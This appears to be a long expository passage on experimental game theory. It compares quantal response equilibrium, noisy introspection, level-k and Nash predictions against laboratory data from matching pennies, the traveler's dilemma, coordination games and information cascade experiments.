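Experienced subjects ended up making claims near the top of the range with the two smallest penalties, and near the bottom, where the Nash claim is, with the two largest. The idea that people gradually learn to play Nash can explain only the second result. QRE explains both with one parameter, because errors reinforce one another when the penalty is small.

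The fit is far from perfect. At R = 20, the average claim was 31 cents below the logit equilibrium. It was also lower than the average at R = 25, even though the equilibrium claim falls as the penalty rises. Differences between groups of subjects could explain this reversal. Compte compared the same data with a model in which players repeatedly adjust by logit responses. His predicted averages broadly match the data at small penalties. At other penalties, the model predicts a tail of high claims that keeps the average above the minimum, which the data do not support.

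Subjects also departed from Nash equilibrium in two simpler games. In *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, Goeree and colleagues discuss experiments by Russell Cooper and coauthors in which subjects played with random partners. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more than cooperating, subjects still cooperated 20 to 25 percent of the time in the second half of the session. The logit equilibrium with precision λ = 0.4 gives 22 percent. In a battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different ways of coordinating, subjects chose their less preferred option 37 percent of the time. The symmetric Nash equilibrium gives 25 percent, and the logit equilibrium with the same λ gives 39 percent. Goeree and colleagues caution that there is generally no reason to expect a precision that works in one experiment to work in another.

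### Where the plain model fails, and what risk aversion repairs

In asymmetric matching pennies, plain QRE correctly predicts an own-payoff effect but often overstates its size. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, fitted a logit equilibrium to Ochs's games with prizes of 1, 4 and 9 and estimated µ at 0.66 in the game's payoff units. At that value, the model predicts that Row will play Top 73 percent of the time when the prize is 4, but Row played it 56 percent of the time over the 52 rounds in the table above.

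McKelvey and Palfrey converted payoffs to cents, which is why their fitted values for the same game are only about 61 percent. Ochs chose the two players' exchange rates to equalize their expected earnings, so one of Row's payoff units was worth a quarter as much money as one of Column's. Row has less at stake when payoffs are measured in cents, so QRE predicts noisier choices from Row. How much QRE overpredicts here depends partly on which units the researcher thinks are right for measuring errors.

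Goeree and colleagues suspected that subjects were undervaluing the large prize because they disliked risk. They designed a game in which each player has a safe option, paying 160 or 200 cents, and a risky one, paying 10 or 370.

| | Left (safe for Column) | Right (risky for Column) |
|---|---|---|
| Top (safe for Row) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Bottom (risky for Row) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

If players care only about average earnings, then in the Nash equilibrium Row plays Top 53 percent of the time and Column plays Right 53 percent of the time. Column cannot play Right less than half the time in any QRE with the usual independent and identical disturbances. If Column did, Row would earn more from Bottom than from Top, and so would play Top less than half the time. But Right would then pay Column more than Left, so Column would play Right more than half the time, which is a contradiction.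 This argument holds for any amount of noise and does not need the logit formula.

The researchers ran the game with 68 subjects in six sessions of ten rounds each. Column players chose Right 35 percent of the time, and Left was the more common choice in all six sessions. If Left and Right were equally likely to be the more common choice in a session, Left would be more common in all six by chance in one experiment out of 64. Top was played 47 percent of the time. At that frequency, Right paid an average of 201 cents and Left 181, so Column players gave up an average of 20 cents each time they chose Left.

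To allow for risk aversion, Goeree and colleagues replaced each payoff x with a utility of x^(1−r). When r is 0, the player cares only about the average payoff, and a higher r means more aversion to risk. They rescaled the utilities so that 10 cents has a utility of 0 and 370 cents has a utility of 1. Their estimates for this game were r = 0.44 and µ = 0.15. At the observed frequencies, Column's expected utility is 0.62 from Left and 0.53 from Right, so Left, the safe option, is now better. The logit responses to those frequencies are 36 percent Right and 47 percent Top, almost exactly what subjects did.

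This close match is weak evidence by itself, because the model has two free parameters to fit two frequencies. The stronger evidence for risk aversion is that r takes similar values in other experiments. Goeree and colleagues estimated r at 0.42 in Ochs's games, 0.43 in four matching pennies games run by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber, and 0.52 in a separate study of auctions. Risk aversion also helps to explain why multiplying payoffs had no clear effect in McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's games.

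Goeree and colleagues also measured risk aversion without using a game. Each subject made ten choices between a safe lottery paying 200 or 160 cents and a risky one paying 370 or 10 cents, with the chance of the higher prize rising from 10 to 100 percent. A person who cares only about the average payoff would choose the safe lottery four times. The most common number of safe choices was six, and the estimate from all the choices was r = 0.31. When the error and risk parameters from the lotteries were put into the matching pennies game, the predicted point was close to the observed one, with Right chosen slightly more often than in the data. This prediction is much better evidence than the fitted values because it uses no data from the game.

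Risk aversion can't replace QRE, however. In Ochs's games, Column receives either nothing or one fixed prize, so Column's attitude to risk doesn't matter, and Column is indifferent only if Row plays Top half the time. So even with risk-averse players, Nash equilibrium predicts no own-payoff effect for Row. Explaining the data requires both noise and some undervaluing of the large prize.

It is less certain that the undervaluing comes from risk aversion. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets, each giving a small chance of a fixed cash prize. In theory this removes risk aversion, because doubling the tickets doubles the chance of winning and so doubles their value. Goeree and colleagues conclude from their estimate of 0.42 for r that the procedure didn't work. But the estimate could instead reflect something else that makes people respond too weakly to large payoffs.

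They also tried a model in which players misjudge probabilities, and it fitted Ochs's data almost as well as risk aversion did, with a log-likelihood of −2,075.1 against −2,071.9. They count against it that its estimated curve has subjects underweighting small probabilities, whereas research on individual decisions usually finds that people overweight them. The choices in the games alone therefore hardly distinguish between the two explanations, and the preference for risk aversion rests on evidence from outside the games. Adding the risk-aversion parameter r also leaves the error rate µ unexplained, since r barely changes across the three sets of games but the estimates of µ range from 0.010 to 0.150.

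### Twelve games and five predictions

Nash equilibrium predicts choices relatively poorly in these experiments. *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compared QRE with Nash equilibrium and three other concepts. The experiment used 12 two-by-two games, each with a single Nash equilibrium in which both players mix. The 864 subjects, mostly economics and law students in Bonn, played in 108 separate groups of eight. Each subject kept the same role for 200 rounds against random opponents from the group, and saw the opponent's choice after each round.

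The three other models describe people who respond to experience by simple rules:

- Action-sampling equilibrium: a player recalls a sample of the other side's past choices and picks the best response to that sample.
- Payoff-sampling equilibrium: a player recalls equally many past payoffs from each of the two options and picks the option with the higher total.
- Impulse balance equilibrium: a player who would have earned more from the other option feels an impulse towards it, in proportion to the payoff missed. Losses below a level the player could have secured count double. In equilibrium, the expected impulses in the two directions are equal.

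In each model, players' responses to the predicted frequencies must produce those same frequencies. In action-sampling equilibrium, for example, players respond to samples drawn from them. Impulse balance has no parameter to fit, while the sampling models have a sample size and QRE has λ. Selten and Chmura used the same λ for all 12 games.

Selten and Chmura ranked the models from best to worst as impulse balance, payoff sampling, action sampling, QRE and Nash, although the difference between the first two was not statistically significant. But they had made computational errors, which Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) found and corrected in a comment on the paper, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games*. Selten and Chmura had put the best-fitting λ at 8.84, but the corrected value is 1.05, according to *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021).

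The first of the 12 games shows how much this matters. Its payoffs are in points, each worth 1.6 euro cents.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| Bottom | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) reports the choices in one of the sessions with this game. The next table compares them with the predictions, using the corrected sample size of 12 for action sampling and six for payoff sampling.

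| | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| One session, observed | 11% | 68% |
| Nash equilibrium | 9% | 91% |
| QRE, λ = 8.84 (original) | 7% | 88% |
| QRE, λ = 1.05 (corrected) | 4% | 64% |
| Action sampling | 9% | 70% |
| Payoff sampling | 7% | 64% |
| Impulse balance | 7% | 58% |

At the original λ, QRE is nearly the same as Nash and has the same large error for Column. At the corrected value, it is about as close to the data as the other three alternatives. Its main error is now for Row, who played Top more often than in the Nash equilibrium, whereas QRE predicts that Row plays it less often. Column's choices in this session also break the rule that players choose better options more often. Row played Top 11 percent of the time, so Right paid Column more on average than Left, but Column chose Left two thirds of the time. No regular QRE allows this, even though the mistake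 cost Column only about a third of a euro cent per round.

Brunner and coauthors found that, across all the data, Nash clearly fits worst and the other four models fit about equally well. They also applied the models to earlier experiments, including the game with safe and risky options. Impulse balance did much better there than the others, which they attributed to its double weight on losses. When they gave losses the same weight in the other models, QRE and the two sampling models did slightly better than impulse balance.

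In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, a reply to the comment, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but not the conclusion that the four models are equally good. Using a different statistical test on the corrected results, they found that both sampling models fitted significantly better than QRE over all 108 groups, and that impulse balance did so in the six games where the players' payoffs don't add up to a constant. Some of these differences were significant only at the 10 percent level, but no comparison favoured QRE over any of the other three models. They also found that counting losses double makes the sampling models fit worse in their own 12 games, so it may improve the fit only in the game with safe and risky options.

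Both sides agree that all four alternatives outperform Nash equilibrium, but they disagree about the small differences among the four, where the evidence is slightly against QRE. Selten and colleagues also object to fitted parameters in general, because a model whose parameter must be adjusted after the experiment makes no clear prediction beforehand. They note that the λ estimates in the comment range from 0 to 3.62. The objection also applies to the sampling models, whose best sample sizes vary between data sets.

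The success of action sampling raises a further difficulty for QRE. Players in the action-sampling model always choose a best response to their sample, and their choices look noisy only because samples of 12 vary and give slightly wrong impressions of the other side. QRE instead assumes that players' beliefs are exactly right and that the noise is in their choices. Both models come close to the same frequencies, so we cannot use those frequencies to determine which kind of error people make. Experiments with repeated play can show that QRE describes settled behavior better than Nash equilibrium does. They can also refute QRE, as the game with safe and risky options refutes the version without risk aversion.

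### Why settled play is a poor test of introspection

Noisy introspection is a model of players without experience, so the accuracy of its predictions in round 50 isn't evidence for or against it. Subjects who play as predicted by then may have learned from feedback what players in the model work out by reasoning.

Holt (2026), in *Stochastic game theory*, recommends models of learning for the early rounds of a repeated game, placing them between introspection for games played once and equilibrium for settled behavior. Goeree and colleagues suggest in their risk-aversion study that introspection may still help predict the first round.

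The first round is a fair test, but repeated experiments provide few first-round choices relative to their size. Selten and Chmura's 864 subjects made 172,800 choices, but each subject made only one before receiving any feedback. Those 864 first choices are spread over 12 games with two roles each, which leaves 24 or 48 for each role in each game.

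## Experiments with games played once

In a 2001 experiment, Goeree and Holt studied how people choose in a game without any feedback on it. They used ten pairs of games. In one game of each pair, which they call the treasure, most people behave roughly as Nash equilibrium predicts. The other game, the contradiction, has the same structure but some different payoffs, and the prediction fails badly for it.

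The subjects were economics undergraduates at the University of Virginia, in cohorts of ten. Each cohort first played an unrelated game for ten rounds with changing partners, then about six other games once each. The students had therefore made strategic choices for money before they played the one-shot games, but they had not seen how others played those games. The same subjects usually played both games of a pair, with different games in between, and the order of the two alternated between sessions. Earnings averaged about $35 for two hours.

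The predictions below use µ = 20 cents for every logit response and t = 4 for noisy introspection, as in the running example. Nobody fitted these values to the ten pairs, so the direction of a predicted change is more informative than its exact size.

### Claims at opposite ends of the range

In the traveler's dilemma, 50 subjects made claims between 180 and 300 cents, once with a penalty R of 180 cents for the higher claim and once with a penalty of 5 cents.

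| | Average claim, R = 180 | Average claim, R = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 201 | 280 |
| Nash equilibrium | 180 | 180 |
| Level 1 | 180 | 290 |
| Logit equilibrium | 181 | 268 |
| Noisy introspection | 181 | 261 |

Every model except Nash equilibrium predicts the shift. Level 1 does so without any noise in its own choice, because the best response to a random claim is 290 when the penalty is small and 180 when it is large. This pair is strong evidence against both Nash equilibrium and rationalizability, but it does little to show which alternative is right.

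The individual claims fit less well than the averages. With the large penalty, close to 80 percent of subjects claimed exactly 180. For the overall average to reach 201, the others must have averaged roughly 285, a mistake that cost them almost two dollars each. A logit response with µ = 20 predicts such mistakes in fewer than 2 percent of cases. These subjects may have misunderstood the game or overlooked the penalty.

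With the small penalty, about the same proportion chose the highest claim. The published chart groups claims into ten-cent ranges, but if these subjects chose exactly 300, neither regular QRE nor noisy introspection can explain their choice. Both predict that 299 will be at least as common as 300, because it never pays less. A round number at the top of the range may be easier to choose than 299, and the mistake costs only a few cents.

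### Matching pennies with a prize of 320 or 44

The running example comes from the second pair. Fifty subjects, 25 in each role, played three versions of matching pennies that differed only in Row's prize at Top and Left. When the prize was 80 cents, which makes the game symmetric, 48 percent of Row players chose Top and 48 percent of Column players chose Left, as close to an even split as 25 players can get. The prize was 320 cents in one asymmetric version and 44 cents in the other.

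When the payoff is 44 cents, Top pays Row little more than 40 whatever Column does, so Bottom, which can pay 80, looks better. In the Nash equilibrium, Row still chooses Top half the time, but Column now chooses Left ten times out of eleven.

| | Top, prize 320 | Right, prize 320 | Bottom, prize 44 | Left, prize 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 96% | 84% | 92% | 80% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 87.5% | 50% | 91% |
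| Level 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Levels 1 and 2, equal numbers | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Logit equilibrium, µ = 20 | 82% | 78% | 64% | 64% |
| Logit equilibrium, µ = 3 for Row and 23 for Column | 98% | 84% | 87% | 78% |
| Noisy introspection, µ = 20, t = 4 | 99.6% | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| Noisy introspection, µ = 7, t = 4 | almost 100% | 99.6% | 92% | 85% |

Nash equilibrium is roughly correct about Column's choices but completely wrong about Row's. Level 1 fits Row's choices but leaves Column indifferent, when most Column players clearly expected Row to go for the larger payoff. Goeree and Holt take this as evidence that at least some subjects reason beyond the first step.

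With a prize of 320, the data hardly distinguish noisy introspection from a logit equilibrium. No common value of µ gives a logit equilibrium in which Row plays Top more than about 85 percent of the time, and 24 of the 25 Row players chose it. But if the true rate were 85 percent, at least 24 would choose Top about one time in eleven. For Column, the logit equilibrium's 78 percent is also well within the sampling error of the observed 21 choices out of 25.

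The 44-cent version is harder for QRE to explain. In the logit equilibrium with a common µ, Row never chooses Bottom more than about 65 percent of the time, even if µ can differ between the two games. Subjects chose Bottom 23 times out of 25, which would happen about once in 400 experiments at that rate. Row's preference for Bottom is weak in equilibrium because Row correctly expects Left to be common and so sees little difference between the two options.

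With a separate µ for each role, 3 cents for Row and 23 cents for Column, the equilibrium comes within about five percentage points of all four observations. But the experimenters assigned roles at random, and it is hard to see why being Row should make a student nearly eight times as precise. At the observed frequencies with the 320 prize, Row chose more decisively than Column even though Row had only 11 cents at stake and Column had 37. Friedman and Mauersberger's symmetry condition rules out this pattern, and it rules out the 44-cent data for the same reason.

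Noisy introspection attributes Row's decisiveness to a mistaken belief. Row expects Left about half the time and therefore thinks that 113 cents are at stake, not 11. In the second game, though, the same belief makes Bottom worth only about 18 cents more than Top, so µ = 20 predicts a much weaker preference for Bottom than subjects showed. Lowering µ to 7 fixes this but makes Column's predicted choices far too accurate when the prize is 320. Noise that grows with the size of the payoffs might explain both games, but two games with 25 players per role are not enough to establish that.

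The simplest account that does well in both is an even mixture of level-1 and level-2 players, with a few errors added. In this account, all Row players follow the larger payoff, but only the level-2 Column players anticipate this. So although the matching pennies data favour wrong beliefs over the correct beliefs of QRE, they don't show that the wrong beliefs come from reasoning that gets noisier with each step.

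### When coordination is risky

Two of the ten pairs are coordination games, which have several Nash equilibria, so Nash equilibrium alone does not predict a single outcome. In the minimum-effort game, two players each choose an effort, which is a whole number from 110 to 170. Each player earns, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort. If c is below 1, any pair of equal efforts is a Nash equilibrium. Raising one's own effort costs more without raising the minimum, and lowering it reduces the minimum by more than it saves.

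With an effort cost of c = 0.1, subjects mostly chose the maximum effort of 170, while with c = 0.9 most chose the minimum of 110. Nash equilibrium is consistent with both results but does not predict either. Level 1 predicts 164 at the low cost and 116 at the high cost. The logit equilibrium predicts averages of about 147 and 133, and noisy introspection about 146 and 134. These three models correctly predict higher effort at the low cost, because choosing too much effort then reduces a player's payoff only slightly, while choosing too little reduces it a lot. The reverse is true at the high cost. Both noisy models need a µ well below 20 to produce choices as concentrated as the subjects' choices.

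The other coordination game is less favourable to the alternatives. Row chooses L or H, and Column chooses L, H or a secure option S. The payoffs in cents are as follows, where x is 0 in the treasure and 400 in the contradiction.

| | H | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 180, 180 | 0, 0 | 0, 40 |
| L | 0, 0 | 90, 90 | x, 40 |

Column has no good reason to choose S, since choosing L or H by coin toss earns more on average whatever Row does. The value of x therefore shouldn't matter to rational players, and it doesn't change the Nash equilibria. But a Row player who thinks Column might choose S will find L tempting when x is 400, and a Column player who foresees this should avoid H.

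When x was 0, 96 percent of Row players and 84 percent of Column players chose H. When x was 400, the figures fell to 64 and 76 percent, and more than half of the pairs failed to coordinate on either L or H. Noisy introspection correctly predicts a fall, but a much larger one, from 96 to 5 percent for Row players and from 95 to 20 percent for Column players. A level-1 Row player would always choose L when x is 400, because L is worth 163 cents against a random Column player and H is worth 60. Nearly everyone also chooses L in the logit equilibrium on the principal branch, although another logit equilibrium at the same µ has nearly everyone choosing H.

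Most Row players evidently worked out that Column would not settle for 40 cents. Models that start from random play and add a lot of noise at the next step fail to predict this, because they assume Row expects Column to choose S about a quarter of the time. People seem to be better at seeing that an option is bad for someone else than a growth factor of 4 implies, at least when the option is as plainly bad as this one.

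### An option outside every equilibrium

The economist David Kreps devised a game to show that sensible people might choose the one option that no Nash equilibrium includes. Goeree and Holt scaled its payoffs down to the following amounts in cents.

| | Left | Middle | Non-Nash | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 200, 50 | 0, 45 | 10, 30 | 20, −250 |
| Bottom | 0, −250 | 10, −100 | 30, 30 | 50, 40 |

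Top with Left is an equilibrium, and so is Bottom with Right. In a third equilibrium, Row mixes Top and Bottom while Column mixes Left and Middle. The option names are for the reader, and Non-Nash is so named because it is in none of these equilibria. Kreps expected Column players to prefer Non-Nash, because choosing another column instead could gain them at most 20 cents but could lose them a dollar or more.

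About two thirds of the 25 Column players did choose Non-Nash, and about a quarter chose Left. Among Row players, 68 percent chose Top. Goeree and Holt then raised the payoffs for the outcome (Bottom, Right) to 350 and 400, which changes none of the pure equilibria. In this version, the treasure, 96 percent of a new group of Row players chose Bottom and 84 percent of Column players chose Right.

Level 1 predicts the most common choice of both players in both versions. So does noisy introspection, which predicts 59 percent Top and 90 percent Non-Nash for the original version. QRE predicts Column's choice correctly but not Row's. On its principal branch, 96 percent of Column players choose Non-Nash. Row players in the model correctly expect this and prefer the 30 cents from Bottom to the 10 cents from Top, so only 27 percent of them choose Top. As in matching pennies, real Row players seem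 to have paid more attention to the largest payoff in their own row than an accurate forecast of Column would justify.

In this case, however, they were right to do so, because some Column players chose Left. Given how often Row chose Bottom, Left lost those Column players 46 cents on average, while Non-Nash would have earned them 30. A mistake that expensive should be rare in any logit model with µ near 20, but it makes sense for a level-2 player, who is certain that Row will choose Top and so expects 50 cents from Left and 30 from Non-Nash. A population that is two thirds level 1 and one third level 2 would produce 67 percent Top, 67 percent Non-Nash and 33 percent Left, close to the actual choices.

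That is encouraging for the level-k model, but the matching pennies data fit best with these proportions reversed. With so few players, an even split is also reasonably consistent with both sets of data. A researcher who can choose new proportions for each game can fit many different results.

### When a mistake costs two cents

The remaining five pairs include games in which players move in turn or don't know each other's payoffs. In several of them, the contradiction arises because another player would lose very little by making a mistake.

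In one game, the first player can take a safe payoff or let the second player choose between a good outcome for both and a punishment for both. When punishing was costly for the second player, most first players trusted the second player, and nobody punished. When it cost only 2 cents, a majority of first players took the safe payoff. Goeree and Holt then multiplied the payoffs by five but kept the cost of punishing at 2 cents, and 80 percent of pairs ended at the safe outcome. Backward induction predicts the same outcome in every version, because punishing is always a mistake. But a logit player with µ = 20 would be almost indifferent to losing 2 cents and would punish 48 percent of the time.

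Threats work similarly. In another pair of games, the first player can take more at the second player's expense, and the second player can pay to retaliate. When retaliating cost 40 cents, 88 percent of first players took more and met no retaliation. When it cost 2 cents, the 25 pairs of players divided about evenly among three outcomes: the first player didn't take more, the first player did and the second retaliated, or the first player did and the second didn't retaliate.

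Error or revenge could explain this result, since a second player who has just lost money may enjoy retaliating enough to pay 2 cents for it. The same problem arises in the bargaining pair, where two players take turns proposing how to divide an amount that shrinks if they fail to agree. When it shrank from $5 to $2, the first player should have demanded $3.00, and the average demand was $2.83. When it shrank to 50 cents, the first player should have demanded $4.50, but the average was only $3.38. First players may have feared that others would reject a low offer by mistake, or on purpose because it was unfair. The games with simultaneous moves are better tests of QRE and noisy introspection because players cannot retaliate in them.

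### Could simpler motives explain the results?

Goeree and Holt considered whether subjects were playing correctly but trying to maximize something other than their own average earnings. One possibility is inequity aversion, a dislike of earning more or less than the other person. It may well matter in the bargaining game and the games with punishments, but it makes the prediction for matching pennies worse.

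Suppose that Column loses a quarter of a cent in satisfaction for every cent by which Row is ahead. When the prize is 320, the outcome at Top and Left is then worth −30 to Column instead of 40, and the outcome at Bottom and Right is worth 30. Column is indifferent between Left and Right only if Row chooses Top 31 percent of the time. Nash equilibrium with inequity aversion therefore predicts that Row will choose Top less often than it does without inequity aversion, but the subjects chose Top 96 percent of the time. In the minimum-effort game, every common effort level is still an equilibrium under inequity aversion, so inequity aversion can't explain why the cost of effort matters so much.

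Altruism is a better candidate explanation for the 320 version. If Column values each cent that Row earns at 0.137 cents, Column is indifferent when Row plays Top about 95 percent of the time. But the same degree of altruism predicts that Row plays Top 47 percent of the time when the prize is 44, and only 8 percent of Row players did. Altruism would have to be combined with noise or wrong beliefs to account for both results.

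A second possible explanation is caution. Subjects might follow the maximin rule, choosing the option with the best worst case, whenever a game is new to them. In the Kreps game, that option is Non-Nash. The rule yields no prediction in matching pennies, where both options have a worst case of 40 cents for either player. In every version of the traveler's dilemma and the minimum-effort game, it predicts the lowest number, but most subjects chose high numbers when the penalty or the cost of effort was small.

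The Kreps data could also reflect loss aversion, since Non-Nash is the only choice with which the Column player can't lose money. Goeree and Holt tested this by adding 300 cents to every payoff, which made losses impossible, and running the game with 50 new subjects. Of the Column players, 64 percent still chose Non-Nash. A logit model also predicts that adding the same amount to every payoff won't change behavior, since it depends only on payoff differences. Few of the other games involve losses.

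These tests show that no single motive of this kind explains the whole set of games, but they do not rule out more elaborate versions. Leng, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China*, mention two later attempts to explain the results. Mathias Erlei argued in 2008 that social preferences that differ from person to person account for most of the ten contradictions, including the one in matching pennies. Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey argued in 2011 that players are unsure how likely the other player's choices are and dislike the uncertainty. Their idea is somewhat similar to noisy introspection, in which players also cannot predict each other well.

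### The same games in China

Leng and colleagues ran both asymmetric matching pennies games at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2012. Their payoffs had the same proportions as the originals, but the 164 subjects played each game for 50 rounds and knew this from the start. Some kept one partner and others changed partners every round. The instructions also explained the payoffs in sentences instead of in a matrix.

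The choices closest to one-shot play in these data are those each subject made in the first round of their first game. The middle column of the next table pools these choices, from 41 players in each role for each game. The last column covers all rounds of the sessions in which partners changed.

| | Virginia, played once | China, first round | China, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top, prize 320 | 96% | 56% | 53% |
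| Right, prize 320 | 84% | 66% | 73% |
| Bottom, prize 44 | 92% | 68% | 60% |
| Left, prize 44 | 80% | 66% | 72% |

The Chinese Row players were far less attracted to the large prize. Over 50 rounds, they chose Top at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the 50 percent predicted by Nash equilibrium, and Leng and colleagues conclude that the game showed essentially no own-payoff effect. Comparing the two games still shows some effect, since subjects chose Top 53 percent of the time when it offered the large prize and 40 percent when it offered the small one, but the researchers say the data are too noisy to confirm or reject an own-payoff pattern.

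Leng and colleagues suggest that people from collectivist cultures may be better at taking another person's perspective, which is what finding a mixed equilibrium requires. Their data give a reason to doubt this. In the 320 version, Column players chose Left about 27 percent of the time, so Top earned Row 65 percent more than Bottom. Row players who understood how Column was playing would have chosen Top nearly always, because staying close to the Nash frequency meant earning less in round after round.

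The design may explain part of the difference, because people who know they will play 50 times may want to try both options or be unpredictable, and neither motive exists in a game played once. Repetition alone doesn't explain all of it, since players in earlier repeated experiments chose Top or its equivalent roughly 60 percent of the time, but that is much closer to 53 percent than 96 percent is. All the Tsinghua students had also heard of game theory, and 32 percent had taken a course in it. Row players who had taken a course stayed somewhat closer to the Nash frequencies. The study had no American group playing under the same conditions, so it can't separate the effect of culture from these other factors.

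Leng and colleagues also fitted a QRE in which players may care about each other's earnings. Matching their data requires spite, whereas matching the Virginia data requires altruism. The estimated spite is 0.2 in the game with the small prize and 1.2 in the game with the large one. At 1.2, a subject would feel better off giving up a dollar to reduce a stranger's earnings by a dollar. The parameter seems more likely to reflect something the model leaves out, such as wrong beliefs, than actual spite.

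The study is therefore a reason for caution about generalizing the 96 percent figure, but it is only a weak test of noisy introspection. It does not show whether Chinese students would play the game differently if they played it only once.

### Thirty-seven matrix games

Goeree and Holt chose the ten pairs to show Nash equilibrium at its best and at its worst, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often it fails in general. The choice also affects later comparisons that reuse the data. Wright and Leyton-Brown refitted several models to ten of these games, with 500 choices in all. Nash equilibrium with random errors added predicted worse than QRE, noisy introspection and level-k when they averaged its predictions over each game's equilibria. But it did about as well as quantal level-k when they used whichever equilibrium turned out to match the choices best. That result was helped by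 the number of equilibria available and by the treasures, the games chosen to show Nash equilibrium at its best.

Goeree and Holt used a larger set of simpler games for the main test of their own model. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* reports estimates of µ and t from 37 one-shot matrix games and compares the model's accuracy with that of several alternatives, including Nash equilibrium and the logit equilibrium. The data include choices that Guyer and Rapoport published in *2 × 2 games played once* (1972), almost thirty years before the model existed, so nobody could have selected those games to favor it.

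The estimate of t is 4.1. A player whose own choice has an error parameter of µ predicts the other's choice with a parameter of 4.1µ, and predicts what the other expects with about 17µ. By the third step of prediction, the parameter is near 69µ. Players in these games thus behave as if they think only roughly about the other person's incentives, and hardly at all about what the other person thinks of theirs. Goeree and Holt found the estimate roughly consistent with one by Dorothea Kübler and Georg Weizsäcker from experiments on information cascades, a very different setting in which people choose one after another and try to infer what earlier players knew.

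An estimate of t above 1 is evidence against equally precise reasoning at every step. It does not show that noise keeps growing with each step, because with t near 4 the later steps hardly affect the prediction. Noisy introspection also has one more parameter than the logit equilibrium, so a somewhat better fit to the games used for estimation would be weak evidence in its favour.

Many simple games don't distinguish between the models. *Summary on Goeree and Holt (2004)*, a reader's notes on the article, lists the following game among those Goeree and Holt revisited.

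| | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| S | 10, 19 | 4, −7 |
| R | −14, 4 | 19, 10 |

According to the notes, nearly everyone in both roles chose S. Both players choosing S is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both choosing R, and in a third equilibrium Row chooses S 19 percent of the time and Column 38 percent. Nash equilibrium alone gives no reason to expect the first of these, but level 1 does, because S is better for each player against an opponent who chooses at random.

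At µ = 5 points, the logit equilibrium has 99 percent of players in each role choosing S, while noisy introspection with t = 4 has 87 percent of Row players and 92 percent of Column players choosing it. The observed choices would then favour QRE. At µ = 2, both models predict that almost everyone will choose S, but QRE now has additional equilibria, including one in which nearly everyone chooses R, so it predicts S only if we select the equilibrium on the principal branch. Noisy introspection makes a single prediction at either value, so its advantage in a game like this is in predicting the outcome beforehand rather than in fitting the choices better.

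## What players believe about others' mistakes

In several of the one-shot games, subjects seemed to act on beliefs that did not match what the other players did. The two models differ most in how they treat beliefs, because QRE requires them to be correct and noisy introspection does not. Researchers can infer these beliefs from people's choices, or ask people what they expect and pay them for accuracy.

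### Working backwards from choices

We can infer a player's beliefs from their choices only if we know how noisy the player's own choices are. In Goeree and Holt's matching pennies game with the 320-cent prize, 84 percent of Column players chose Right. If Column assigns probability p to Top, Right pays an expected 80p − 40 cents more than Left. Under the logit rule, the 84 percent figure implies that p is 91 percent if Column's own error parameter µ is 20 cents, 71 percent if µ is 10, and 60 percent if µ is 5.

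We can be even less sure how noisy Column thinks Row is. Suppose Column thinks Row expects an even split and so sees Top as 120 cents better than Bottom. Column must then think Row's µ is about 51 if Column's own µ is 20 (two and a half times as large), or about 136 if Column's own µ is 10 (nearly fourteen times as large). To estimate both numbers, researchers need choices from several games and have to assume that the noise is the same in all of them.

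In *Ignoring the rationality of others* (2003), Georg Weizsäcker used data from three experiments with two-player matrix games to estimate two variants of QRE. QRE requires players to be right about the noise in their opponent's choices, but each variant has one parameter for the noise in a player's own choices and another for the noise the player attributes to the opponent. Because people differ, Weizsäcker estimated how both parameters were distributed among the subjects. On average, subjects played as if they significantly underestimated their opponent's rationality.

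This supports the first step of noisy introspection, in which a player's prediction of the other is noisier than the player's own choice. But it doesn't show that subjects thought about their opponents and judged them careless. A level-1 player who never considers the opponent's payoffs also behaves as if the opponent chose at random, so the estimate may measure inattention. The two parameters also don't determine what happens at deeper steps, such as what Row thinks Column thinks of Row.

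### Learning from a line of predecessors

Deeper steps are easier to study when people act one after another and can see earlier choices. In an experiment Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997, the experimenters picked one of two urns at random. Urn A held two balls marked a and one marked b, and urn B held one marked a and two marked b. Six participants took turns guessing which urn it was, and each earned $2 for a correct guess. Before guessing, each privately saw one ball drawn from the urn and heard all the earlier guesses.

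Suppose the first two participants guess A and the third draws a b ball. If the first two both drew a balls, the evidence favours urn A by two to one, and the third participant should also guess A. The fourth participant should then ignore the third guess, because the third participant would have guessed A with either ball. From then on, everyone should guess A whatever they draw. Economists call this an information cascade.

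The third participant's best guess depends on how reliable the first two guesses are. If each of the first two participants guesses against their own ball with probability e, a guess of A favours urn A by only (2 − e) to (1 + e). Two such guesses outweigh the third participant's own ball only if e is below about 24 percent. A third participant who thinks the others make mistakes more often than that should guess the urn that their own ball favours.

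The fourth participant also has to consider what the third thought of the first two. If the third thought the first two were guessing at random, the third guess reflects the third participant's own ball and is new evidence. A participant who thinks everyone distrusts earlier guesses in this way will therefore become more confident with each further identical guess, although in a true cascade the later guesses add no information.

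Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004), in *Limited depth of reasoning and failure of cascade formation in the laboratory*, had participants decide whether to pay a small fee to see a ball that gave them private information. In equilibrium, only the first participant pays. The second has no reason to, because a ball that agreed with the first guess would change nothing and one that disagreed would only make the odds even. But if the second participant thinks the first guesses against their own ball one time in five, they will expect the first guess to be right only 60 percent of the time and the second ball to be right 67 percent of the time, so buying makes sense if the fee is low enough.

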